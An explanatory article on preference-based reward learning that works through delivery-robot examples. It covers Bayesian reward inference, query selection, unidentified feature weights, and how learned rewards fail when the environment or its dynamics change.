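# Unasked preference questions and the failure of learned rewards in new environments

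## How does an agent learn a reward from preference questions?

Preference-based reward learning gives a machine a goal without anyone writing the goal down. A person repeatedly says which of two possible courses of behaviour is better. A learning algorithm then looks for a scoring rule that would explain the answers, and the machine acts to score well under that rule. Roboticists use the method for robot arms, simulated cars and delivery robots. Developers of language models use a large-scale version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) call RLHF the dominant technique for aligning decision-making agents with human intentions.

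The older ways of giving a machine a goal have known problems. An engineer can write the scoring rule by hand, but it is easy to leave something out. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway, where a rule that rewards matching the speed of traffic omits the safe distance to the cars in front and behind. Each omission means more tuning. Alternatively, the machine can watch a person do the task and infer the rule, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But few people can steer a many-jointed robot arm through a good demonstration, and comparing two finished attempts takes less skill than performing one. People also don't always want the machine to behave as they do. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, cite driving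 research in which people preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did.

### Trajectories and the linear reward

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a delivery robot. At each moment the robot is in some state, such as its position, and takes an action, such as turning into a particular street. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action, or with what probability. A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, here a route from the depot to the customer's door. The dynamics determine which trajectories are possible and rule out, for example, a route through a wall.

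A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how much a person wants it. In most of the robotics work it has a simple form. The designer picks some features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as minutes spent or metres of grass crossed. Adding up each feature over the steps of a trajectory ξ gives a list of totals, Φ(ξ). Each feature has a weight, the number saying how much one unit of it adds to or takes from the reward. With the weights collected in a list w, the reward is

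R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ).

The robot can measure the features. The weights are in the customer's head, and learning the reward comes down to learning them.

Suppose a route has two features, minutes of travel and tens of metres of grass crossed. Route A takes 12 minutes on pavement, so its totals are (12, 0). Route B takes 9 minutes and crosses 20 metres of lawn, so its totals are (9, 2). A hurried customer with weights (−1, −0.5) scores A at −12 and B at −10, and so prefers B. A customer who cares about the lawn and has weights (−1, −2.5) scores A at −12 and B at −14, and so prefers A.

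The linear form is restrictive. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. To express every ranking of the targets, a linear reward would need several hand-made features, such as the distance to each target, whereas a nonlinear reward could use just two, the speed and angle of the shot. Neural networks can represent nonlinear rewards, but the same researchers say they usually need tens of thousands of preference queries. The designer's choice of features also matters, since no weight can represent something that nobody thought to measure. Still, it helps to understand the linear case first, because it shows exactly which facts about the person an answer bears on.

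### What one answer teaches

A preference query asks a person which of two or more trajectories they prefer. The person gives a choice and nothing about its strength, and people waver, so the learner needs a model of how choices arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which roboticists often call Boltzmann rationality:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])).

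When the two rewards are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance. With β = 1, a one-point advantage for A makes A the choice 73% of the time, and a three-point advantage makes it 95%. β represents how consistently the person follows their own reward. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) tunes β in simulations until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the true reward. Other answer models exist, including one with an "about equal" option, but in these too the chance of each answer depends on the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward would not change any answer.

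With a linear reward, the difference in reward between trajectories A and B is w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)). A feature with the same value in both trajectories drops out of the sum, so the agent can learn about the weights from an answer only through the features that differ.

The learner begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that it holds before anyone has answered anything. Tung and colleagues, for example, use a uniform prior over all weight lists of length at most one. (Some such limit on length keeps the answer unique; otherwise larger weights and a more consistent person would look alike.) When the person picks option q from query Q, Bayes' rule gives the new distribution:

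p(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · p(w).

The learner multiplies the old probability of each candidate list of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The result is the reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the person's answers.

Suppose the robot thinks the two customers above are equally likely, and asks its customer to choose between A and B. The hurried customer would pick A with probability 0.12 and the lawn-lover with probability 0.88. If the customer picks A, the probability that the customer is the lawn-lover rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. A second, independent answer with the same probabilities would raise it to about 98%. After K answers, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the product of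 the probabilities of the K answers under that reward, provided that the answers are independent once the reward is fixed.

In practice, weights vary continuously, so the software cannot list every candidate. It draws a sample of weight lists from the posterior and computes with those. This works well for a handful of weights but takes a lot of computation for the millions of parameters in a neural network.

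### Why the learner chooses its questions

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik note, and each choice takes a person's time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set the agent the goal of producing behaviour that people prefer while making as few queries as possible. A thousand recorded trajectories allow 499,500 different pairs, but most would teach the learner little, either because it can already predict the answer or because the person could not tell the options apart.

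So the learner scores each candidate question with a rule called an acquisition function and asks the one that scores best. Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so in practice learners choose one question at a time, updating the posterior and rescoring the candidates after each answer.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early rule, volume removal, which selects the query expected to remove the largest volume of candidate reward weights. In a simulated driving task, it reached the desired reward faster than a method that did not choose its questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found that a query showing the person two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under this rule, even though the answer provides no information. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues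 argue that volume removal had worked because the search for the best query tends to stop at a local optimum, which is often a more useful question. Even then, the questions can be hard for people to answer. For example, a robot learning which speed its owner prefers between 0 and 10 metres per second may try to halve the range by asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Their replacement, information gain, has become the standard case. It measures how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and one can write it as a difference of two terms:

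gain(Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The left-hand term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The right-hand term is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights the person might have. A good query is one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the learner cannot predict.

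For routes A and B, the learner assigns equal probability to both answers, so its uncertainty is one bit. Each customer's own uncertainty is about 0.53 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.47 bits. If the contrast is doubled, so that the paved route takes six extra minutes and the short cut crosses 40 metres of lawn, both customers become surer of their choice and the gain rises to 0.87 bits. If the routes are identical, the learner's uncertainty and each customer's are both one bit, so the gain is zero.

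Bıyık, Palan and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people in a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw the behaviour that each learned reward produced, and they preferred the behaviour from information gain. The same framework includes a stopping rule: the agent subtracts each question's cost from its information gain and stops asking when the result is negative for even the best remaining question.

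Zhou and Biyik still describe information gain as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters. For neural networks, the more common rule is disagreement, where several networks are trained and the agent asks the question on which their predictions differ most. Zhou and Biyik's method brings information gain to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the parameters.

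None of these rules can select a question that is not among the candidates. Tung and colleagues point out that the environment's dynamics determine which trajectories are feasible and which features anyone can observe, so a robot that learns in a district without gravel has no gravel route to show. It may correctly apply its stopping rule and stop asking questions while the weight on gravel is still very uncertain. Ellis and colleagues also object that information gain counts uncertainty about every weight equally, whether or not the weight will affect any later decision.

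### Three ways for the setting to change

People learn rewards instead of copying good behaviour largely because they hope to reuse them. Arora and Doshi, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a policy, meaning a rule that maps each state to an action, can become useless after even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions. The reward still applies because the person wants the same thing as before, so the agent can use it to make a new plan. This argument holds for the true reward, but a learned reward is an estimate, and Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2017 that it depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that came up during training.

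The training environment is the setting in which people give their preferences, and the deployment environment is the setting in which the agent uses the learned reward. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations that arise in the two environments. It can have several causes, which affect the learned reward differently.

In the simplest case, familiar features take values in the new environment that the agent did not see in training. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, built such a case for a delivery robot. The training map had 12 street segments with distances between 1 and 5. The test maps used real street data with distances from 0.9 to 405, though most were near the low end. An error of 0.1 in the weight on distance changes a segment's score by at most 0.5 on the training map, but by about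 40 on the longest test segment.

The dynamics can change as well. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues had a learner ask about the movements of one make of robot arm as it fed a patient, then tested the learned reward on another make. The patient's wishes were the same, but a different arm can make different movements, so the agent faces different choices. Unlocking a gate would change the dynamics for the delivery robot. If the quickest route then leads through a flower bed that no earlier route could reach, the weight on flower beds starts to matter.

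Finally, the agent's own optimisation can cause the shift even when the environment doesn't change. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual training loop. The agent's policy, which is random at first, produces stretches of behaviour, and a person or a simulated judge compares pairs of them. The software fits a reward to the answers, the agent trains on that reward, and the loop repeats. Each round moves the agent toward behaviour that scores high and away from the behaviour that the judge compared. If the learned reward overrates some odd manoeuvre, optimisation is a good way to find it. Further rounds of questions can correct the error, but only while someone is still answering them.

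These changes often occur together, as when a new robot arm also produces new feature values. All of them require the agent to choose between trajectories unlike those that people compared. A learned reward can be good enough for every decision in the training environment while the part needed in a new environment remains undetermined. The agent's success in training doesn't reveal this, because no choice there depended on that part.

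## Why does a feature that never varied stay unknown?

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in summer. The robot scores routes on three features: minutes of travel, metres of lawn crossed and metres of ice crossed. The designer fixes the weight on minutes at −1, so the other two weights are in minutes per metre. A lawn weight of −1 means the customer would accept one extra minute to avoid crossing one metre of lawn. The customer answers the robot's questions, and the robot uses the learned reward to pick good routes all summer. But no summer route has ice on it, so the summer answers, however many there are, leave the ice weight exactly where the prior put it.

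### How the feature cancels

With a linear reward, the weights w affect an answer only through the product w · δ, where δ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the difference between the two routes' feature totals. Suppose a summer question compares a 12-minute route on pavement with a 9-minute route across 5 metres of lawn. Then δ is (3, −5, 0), so w · δ = 3w_min − 5w_lawn + 0·w_ice. If a customer's minute and lawn weights are both −1, w · δ is 2, and with β = 1 the customer picks the pavement 88% of the time. Because the ice weight is multiplied by 0, this probability is the same whether that weight is −3, 0 or 50.

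The same thing can happen with any combination of features. Let u be a change of the weights that is orthogonal to every difference shown so far, meaning that u · δ = 0 for each question. Then for any number t,

(w + tu) · δ = w · δ + t(u · δ) = w · δ,

and every answer has the same probability under w + tu as under w. Such a u is an unconstrained direction. In the summer example it is (0, 0, 1), a change in the ice weight alone. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this argument for a person who never makes mistakes, so that each answer becomes an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves all the inequalities satisfied. The multiple can be as large as one likes, so it can be large enough to reverse a preference in some other environment where u does matter.

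To see what happens to the posterior, write the weights as v + tu, where v is the part that affects the answers and t is the unknown amount of u. Bayes' rule gives

p(v, t | answers) ∝ P(answers | v) · p(v, t), and so p(t | v, answers) = p(t | v).

If the prior treats t and v as independent, the posterior for t is the same as its prior. Statisticians call a quantity like t unidentified, and they have known this result for decades. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch": the analysis always works if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical. The prior's influence on an unidentified quantity never fades as data arrive, as it normally would, which is why *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a working paper on statistical decisions, treats a badly chosen prior as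 a bigger worry in such models.

The software gives no warning that the ice weight is unknown, because with a proper prior the posterior is well defined and the robot can sample from it as usual. A flat prior over all possible ice weights would make the problem visible. By a condition that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) restates, the posterior would then not be a proper distribution, and a sampler would drift along the ice axis without settling. Choosing N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, prevents this without adding any knowledge about ice.

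A feature that varied only slightly is nearly as bad. In a large-sample approximation, one answer adds at most β²d²/4 to the precision (one over the variance) of the ice weight, where d is the difference in metres of ice between the two routes. If the routes differ by 10 centimetres of ice and β = 1, the robot needs at least 400 answers to halve the variance it started with. Larian and colleagues saw this effect in a grid world with lava, where touching lava had by far the largest weight of the four features. Randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in lava contact, so the learner gained little from many of the comparisons. Feedback from an emergency stop worked better there because the stops clustered just before the agent entered lava.

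### The winter delivery

In winter the robot has to choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and crosses 4 metres of ice. Route B takes 12 minutes and has no ice. The difference in reward is

R(A) − R(B) = (−10 + 4w_ice) − (−12) = 2 + 4w_ice.

The ice weight still has its prior, N(0,1). Its mean is zero, so A wins by 2 under the mean weights. But the posterior for the difference has a standard deviation of 4. A is worse whenever the ice weight is below −0.5, which has a posterior probability of 31%. A robot that maximises expected reward ignores this probability because planning for expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes.

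If the true ice weight is −3, route A is worth −22 and route B −12. The robot takes A and gets 10 less than it would have on B, the equivalent of ten minutes. This difference is the regret, the true reward the robot loses by following the learned reward.

The robot's arithmetic is correct. Averaged over the prior, A has an expected regret of about 0.8 and B about 2.8, so A is the right choice for anyone who believes the prior. But nobody had a reason to believe it, and the two alternatives below fit the summer answers just as well. Under N(0,1), a weight of −3 or lower has a probability of about 1 in 740. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 3, that probability is 16%, and the chance that A is worse rises to 43%. If a designer ruled out only a liking for ice, by folding the positive half of N(0,1) onto the negative half, the mean would be −0.8 and the robot would choose B.

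An unconstrained direction is a blind spot only when it changes which behaviour is best in the deployment environment. If the only way to the customer's door is over an icy bridge, every route has the same 4 metres of ice, so the ice weight cancels in winter as it did in summer. If A were 50 minutes faster, only an ice weight below −12.5 could make B the better choice. To find blind spots, the designer therefore has to know something about both the questions and the deployment environment. Blind spots can come from new terrain, but also from a change in the dynamics that makes a neglected weight affect the choice.

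### Two features that always moved together

Even if a feature varies in every question, its weight can stay unknown if it always varies together with another feature. Suppose the robot also measures metres of wet ground. In summer the sprinklers keep the lawns wet and everything else is dry, so every route crosses as many metres of wet ground as of lawn. Every difference between routes then has the form (minutes, x, x), where x is the difference in metres for both lawn and wet ground. The answers depend on the two weights only through their sum, so the unconstrained direction is (0, 1, −1), which raises the weight on lawn and lowers the weight on wet ground by the same amount.

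Suppose the answers show that the sum is −1. The customer may care only about the grass or only about keeping the wheels dry, and in either case would want the same routes all summer. On a rainy autumn day, the pavement is wet too. The first kind of customer wouldn't mind a route with 10 metres of wet pavement, but the second would mind it as much as a 10-minute delay.

With independent N(0,1) priors, the robot divides the effect equally, giving each weight a mean of −0.5. This split comes from the prior, and even changing the units can alter it. If the designer records wet ground in tens of metres and keeps the same N(0,1) prior, the robot attributes 99% of the effect to the lawn, because under that prior wet ground's likely influence per metre is now only a tenth as large.

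This case is also harder to notice than the ice case. The variance of the ice weight stays at 1, which shows that the robot learned nothing about it. Here the variance of each weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the difference between the two weights keeps all of its original variance. A designer who checks the weights one at a time will see apparent progress and miss this, and needs to check combinations of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a similar case with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training and disagreed in the test environment.

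### When the prior links ice to lawn

So far the priors have been independent. A designer might instead suspect that people who are careful about lawns are also careful about ice, and give the two weights a correlation of 0.6. Although none of the summer questions involved ice, learning from them that the lawn weight is −1 lowers the mean of the ice weight from 0 to −0.6 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.8. In winter the robot now prefers B by 0.4, and the chance that A is worse rises from 31% to 55%.

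Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain how this fits with the earlier result. For any given lawn weight, the answers don't change the distribution of the ice weight. They directly changed only the robot's belief about lawns, and its belief about ice changed as a result because the two weights were assumed to be correlated.

Whether this helps depends on where the correlation came from. If the designer took it from other customers' winter answers, it is evidence about people in general, and using it is sensible. If the designer guessed it, the result is also a guess, though it looks like a measurement. For example, a keen gardener may care a lot about the lawn and not mind ice at all, but the robot would still send this customer's parcels on detours all winter. More summer answers make the robot's estimate of the lawn weight more certain,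 but they cannot correct the correlation.

### What fills the gap in a neural network

Many learners adjust a single set of weights until the predictions fit the answers, rather than keeping a posterior. The answers don't determine the ice weight, so something else must.

Training data never update the weights on an input that is zero in every example, so something else determines those weights. Often it is weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied such inputs, including the corner pixels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The weights on these inputs shrink towards zero exponentially with weight decay, but keep their random starting values without it. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural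 Networks* (2025) derives the rate for a network without nonlinearities. At each step, weight decay multiplies the part of the first layer's weights that the data don't affect by a fixed number slightly below one. If that number is 0.9999, then 37% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000.

Giving ice a weight of zero amounts to claiming that the customer doesn't care about it. For a linear reward, weight decay finds the same most likely weights as a bell-curve prior centred on zero, but discards the uncertainty around them. The robot again prefers A by 2, but the 31% is now missing.

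Weight decay can also remove the disagreement between networks that is supposed to reveal an unknown feature. Without weight decay, networks trained from different random starts keep different ice weights and may well disagree about an icy route. Enough weight decay shrinks all their ice weights to zero, so they agree.

An input that stays constant at a nonzero value behaves differently. Suppose the robot reads a thermometer that shows 20 °C all summer. The network's weight on temperature does change in training, but only in step with the constant term, because a constant input and a constant term affect the output in the same way. When the thermometer shows −5 °C, the output shifts by an amount that depends on how training happened to split that effect between the weight and the constant term.

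A feature that did vary in training can also go far outside its old range. The network's predictions there depend partly on its architecture. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so the network's output is made up of linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that outside the training range, the predictions of such networks quickly become straight lines along any direction from the origin. Suppose a network has learned the curve x² for values up to 4. If it continued in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, it would predict 64 at x = 10, but the true value is 100. Ice never varied in training, so the network has no trend to continue for it.

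Networks can behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As the inputs became less familiar, predictions often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals inside the network, leaving its constant terms to determine the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. These results are compatible with the straight-line finding, since Kang and colleagues studied inputs with very many dimensions, such as images, while a robot with three measured features is closer to the straight-line case.

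Kang and colleagues also found a use for this pattern. In one task the network predicted rewards, which were 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining is the best choice for someone who can't see the input, so drifting towards the blind guess made the network more cautious. They did not test rewards learned from comparisons, where the drift might not make it cautious. If a network gave an icy route an average score, and the ice-free routes were long detours with below-average scores, the robot would take the icy route.

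Measures of the network's own uncertainty are not a dependable safeguard. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exactness at Inference*, using a wave-like function far from the training data. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. On those queries, groups of neural networks were confidently wrong, while methods that measure distance from the data rated them the most uncertain of all. This is one artificial function in a recent preprint, but it shows that neither method always works.

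### Why held-out comparisons cannot reveal it

The standard check on a learned reward is held-out accuracy. The developer sets aside some of the person's comparisons, trains on the rest, and measures how often the learned reward predicts the held-out answers. This can show that a learner has memorised its training answers, but not that the ice weight is missing, because the held-out comparisons also come from summer, when the routes have no ice. Every comparison therefore contains the term 0·w_ice, and rewards that differ only in their ice weights, such as −3, 0 and 3, get the same score.

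Other scores computed from the same comparisons are also identical for all three rewards. These include the log-likelihood, which is higher when a learner gives more probability to the actual answers, and any measure of how well calibrated the predicted probabilities are. A developer can't use these comparisons to choose a better prior for the ice weight either. Setting aside more summer comparisons only makes the estimate of summer accuracy more precise.

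If ice appears occasionally, the check becomes possible but remains weak. Suppose 5 of 1,000 held-out comparisons involve ice and the learned reward gets all five wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by half a percentage point, which few developers would notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on a subgroup of cases. It defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well a reward predicts preferences on the training distribution and how well it predicts them on the behaviour that optimisation produces.

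The test itself can be fixed by using comparisons from the place where the robot will work. Ellis and colleagues recommend this for the log-likelihood. If people give their preferences in a simulator and the reward will run on a real robot, the evaluation questions should consist of real-robot trajectories. On one winter question for the delivery robot, with β = 1, the learned reward gives an 88% chance that the customer will pick route A, but a customer whose ice weight is −3 will almost certainly pick B. That single answer moves the mean of the robot's ice weight from 0 to about −1, which makes its reward for B about 2 higher than for A.

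## What if the environment's dynamics change?

In the winter example, the robot failed because it encountered ice for the first time. A robot can also fail when every outcome is familiar and only their probabilities have changed. Two rewards can lead to the same behaviour under one set of dynamics and opposite behaviour under another.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a ramp near the end of its route. It can drive down the ramp or take a slower path that always works. In summer, a robot on the ramp stays upright 90% of the time and tips over 10% of the time. The customer's true reward is 2 for getting down upright, −8 for tipping over and 0 for the slow path, and the delivery ends in every case. The ramp's average reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1, so it is better than the slow path. The ramp also averages 1 under a perverse reward that gives 0 for staying upright and 10 for tipping over.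 If the customer demonstrates the task by remote control and takes the ramp all summer, the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

In winter the ramp ices over and the robot tips half the time. The ramp is now worth −3 under the true reward and 5 under the perverse one. A robot that learned the perverse reward would keep using the ramp, with an average regret of 3 points per delivery.

### Moving reward between outcomes

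Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S'-redistribution, where S' is the state that follows an action. It moves reward among the possible next states while preserving the average. Formally, R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution under dynamics τ if, for every state s and action a,

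E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')], with S' drawn from τ(s, a).

An outcome with zero probability contributes nothing to either average, so its reward can be anything.

Skalse and colleagues used this to derive a negative result about transfer. For any true reward R₁, training dynamics τ₁, deployment dynamics τ₂ and table of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S'-redistribution under τ₁, but whose expected reward under τ₂ is L(s, a) wherever the two dynamics differ. So if the training data can't distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, the data put no limit on the expected reward in deployment wherever the dynamics have changed.

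The ramp shows how the proof works. Let x be the reward for staying upright and y the reward for tipping over. The summer data require 0.9x + 0.1y = 1, and we want 0.5x + 0.5y = L in winter. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so these equations have a solution for every L:

x = 1.25 − 0.25L and y = 2.25L − 1.25.

Setting L = −3 gives the customer's reward and L = 5 gives the perverse one.

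Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even if the dynamics change only slightly, and only in one state, two rewards that fit the data equally well can rank policies in the new environment as differently as the paper's distance measure allows.

This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and when the dynamics change only slightly, reaching it takes extreme rewards. If the chance of tipping rises only from 10% to 11%, a reward that makes the ramp worth 5 must give 361 for tipping over and −39 for staying upright. A learner that considers only rewards between −10 and 10 would rule out this reward, and the one-percentage-point rise could then change the ramp's value by at most 0.2. These limits don't help with the icy ramp, since the perverse reward of 0 and 10 satisfies them.

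### Demonstrations leave this open, but most comparisons don't

The non-transfer theorem applies to demonstrations. A person steering the robot must choose before knowing whether it will tip, so their choice depends on the average reward over the possible outcomes. The formal argument uses the Q-function, which is the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's, for some γ between 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that S'-redistribution never changes the Q-function or anything computed from it. That includes the behaviour of all three standard models of a demonstrator: one who always acts optimally, one who chooses better actions more often, and one who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

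In a trajectory comparison, the customer sees how each attempt ended, so the robot can ask whether they prefer a descent that ended upright or one that ended in a fall. With β = 1, a customer with the true reward would pick the upright descent 99.995% of the time, and one with the perverse reward would pick the fall just as often. A single answer is therefore almost enough to tell which of the two rewards the customer has.

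Skalse and colleagues proved that if comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited answers about every possible stretch of behaviour determine the reward of every transition (a single step from one state to the next) that is possible in training. The only S'-redistribution still possible is the trivial kind, which changes rewards only for outcomes that never occur in training. If the ramp had side rails in summer and the robot never tipped, no question could show a fall, and the reward for falling would stay as unknown as the ice weight.

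This guarantee assumes that the questions cover everything that could happen. A designer who records 20 descents in summer has a 12% chance of recording no falls, and may delete any failed runs before choosing the questions. The ambiguity also returns if the robot asks which of two driving styles is better on average, because the answer then depends on the average over outcomes, as it does in a demonstration. Skalse and Abate note that S'-redistribution also leaves the expected value of a policy unchanged.

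The result also depends on the person making mistakes in the way the model predicts, because the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. If the person never makes mistakes, their answers give only the order of the outcomes, here upright first, slow path second and tipping over last. A reward of 2, 0 and −1 gives the same order as the customer's 2, 0 and −8. Under that milder reward, the ramp is worth 1.7 in summer and 0.5 in winter, so the robot would take it in both seasons. Comparing longer trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. Three safe descents and one fall add up to −2 under the true reward but 5 under the milder one, while four trips on the slow path add up to 0 under both.

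### Potential shaping

If every question compares complete trajectories from the start, the answers leave another ambiguity in the reward. Suppose the reward includes a term that adds a point for each metre the robot climbs and subtracts one for each metre it descends. Every route from the depot to the customer's door has the same net climb, so this term cancels in every comparison.

Potential shaping generalises this idea. It assigns a number h(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

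R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γh(s') − h(s).

Suppose a yard has potential 0, the street outside has potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Leaving the yard then adds 9 to the reward, each further step in the street subtracts 1, and returning to the yard subtracts 10. A robot that leaves immediately and stays out gains 9 and later loses a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. One that leaves and comes straight back gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. The shaping therefore adds nothing in total to any endless trajectory that starts in the yard, and it subtracts 10 from every one that starts in the street.

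By itself, this ambiguity does no harm when the dynamics change, because the extra terms depend on where the robot goes. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way under every possible dynamics exactly when they differ by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. But the discount factor has to stay the same. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after training, leaving the yard still earns 9, but the later losses add up to only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, which gives the robot an artificial incentive worth 8 points to leave.

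Many learners use a simpler reward that depends only on the state and the action. This eliminates S'-redistribution, since there are no separate outcomes to move reward between. Skalse and Abate point out that this only solves the problem if the person's true reward also does not depend on the outcome. The simpler form also makes shaping depend on the dynamics, because the reward must use the average potential of the next state under the training dynamics.

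Suppose the yard gate was always open in training, and the true reward for trying to drive out is −1 because trying uses battery power. The shaped reward for trying is −1 + 9 = 8. If the gate is later locked, the robot stays in the yard whatever it does, but the learned reward still gives 8 for each attempt. The robot therefore pushes against the gate forever, with a discounted regret of 10. Demonstrations with the gate open can't rule out this reward, nor can comparisons of complete trajectories that start in the yard, but a comparison between one step of driving out and one step of waiting could.

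### Learning from experts in two environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when they do. The results apply to demonstrations rather than comparisons, and to rewards that depend only on the state and action. Each expert maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by λ, so every action has some chance of being chosen.

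Suppose the learner knows an expert's policy π exactly. For any list of numbers v(s), one for each state, the policy π is optimal under the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a)v(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and T gives their probabilities. With |S| states, one expert therefore leaves |S| numbers free. An expert with the same reward in another environment gives a formula of the same kind, with its own free numbers. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations with 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward never changes anyone's behaviour, so at least one degree of freedom must remain.

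Rolland and colleagues proved that it is the only one left if and only if

rank [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ] = 2|S| − 1,

where the matrix has one block of rows for each action a, I is the identity matrix, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. When the condition holds, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant, which is enough to plan under any new dynamics.

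The yard with an open gate and the yard with a locked gate satisfy the condition if the lock stops traffic in both directions. The matrix has rank 3, which is the rank needed for two states. The locked gate is useful because it separates the attempt from its result. With λ = 1, an expert who loses 1 unit of reward for each attempt pushes against the locked gate 27% of the time and otherwise waits. Under the faulty learned reward, the expert would push more than 99.9% of the time, so the second set of demonstrations rules that reward out.

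Varying only the discount factor is sometimes enough, provided the actions lead to sufficiently different next states. Restricting the reward to a few known features also makes identification easier. But no number of experts is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own previous value. A reward for sunshine adds the same expected amount to every policy, so no expert's behaviour can reveal it. For the same reason, not knowing it does no harm unless the deployed agent can influence the weather.

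### Two environments that are almost the same

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Real learners have a limited number of demonstrations, so they look for a reward under which each expert is nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this approach fails badly even though the rank condition holds.

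The example has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount b. The two environments together satisfy the rank condition for any b above zero.

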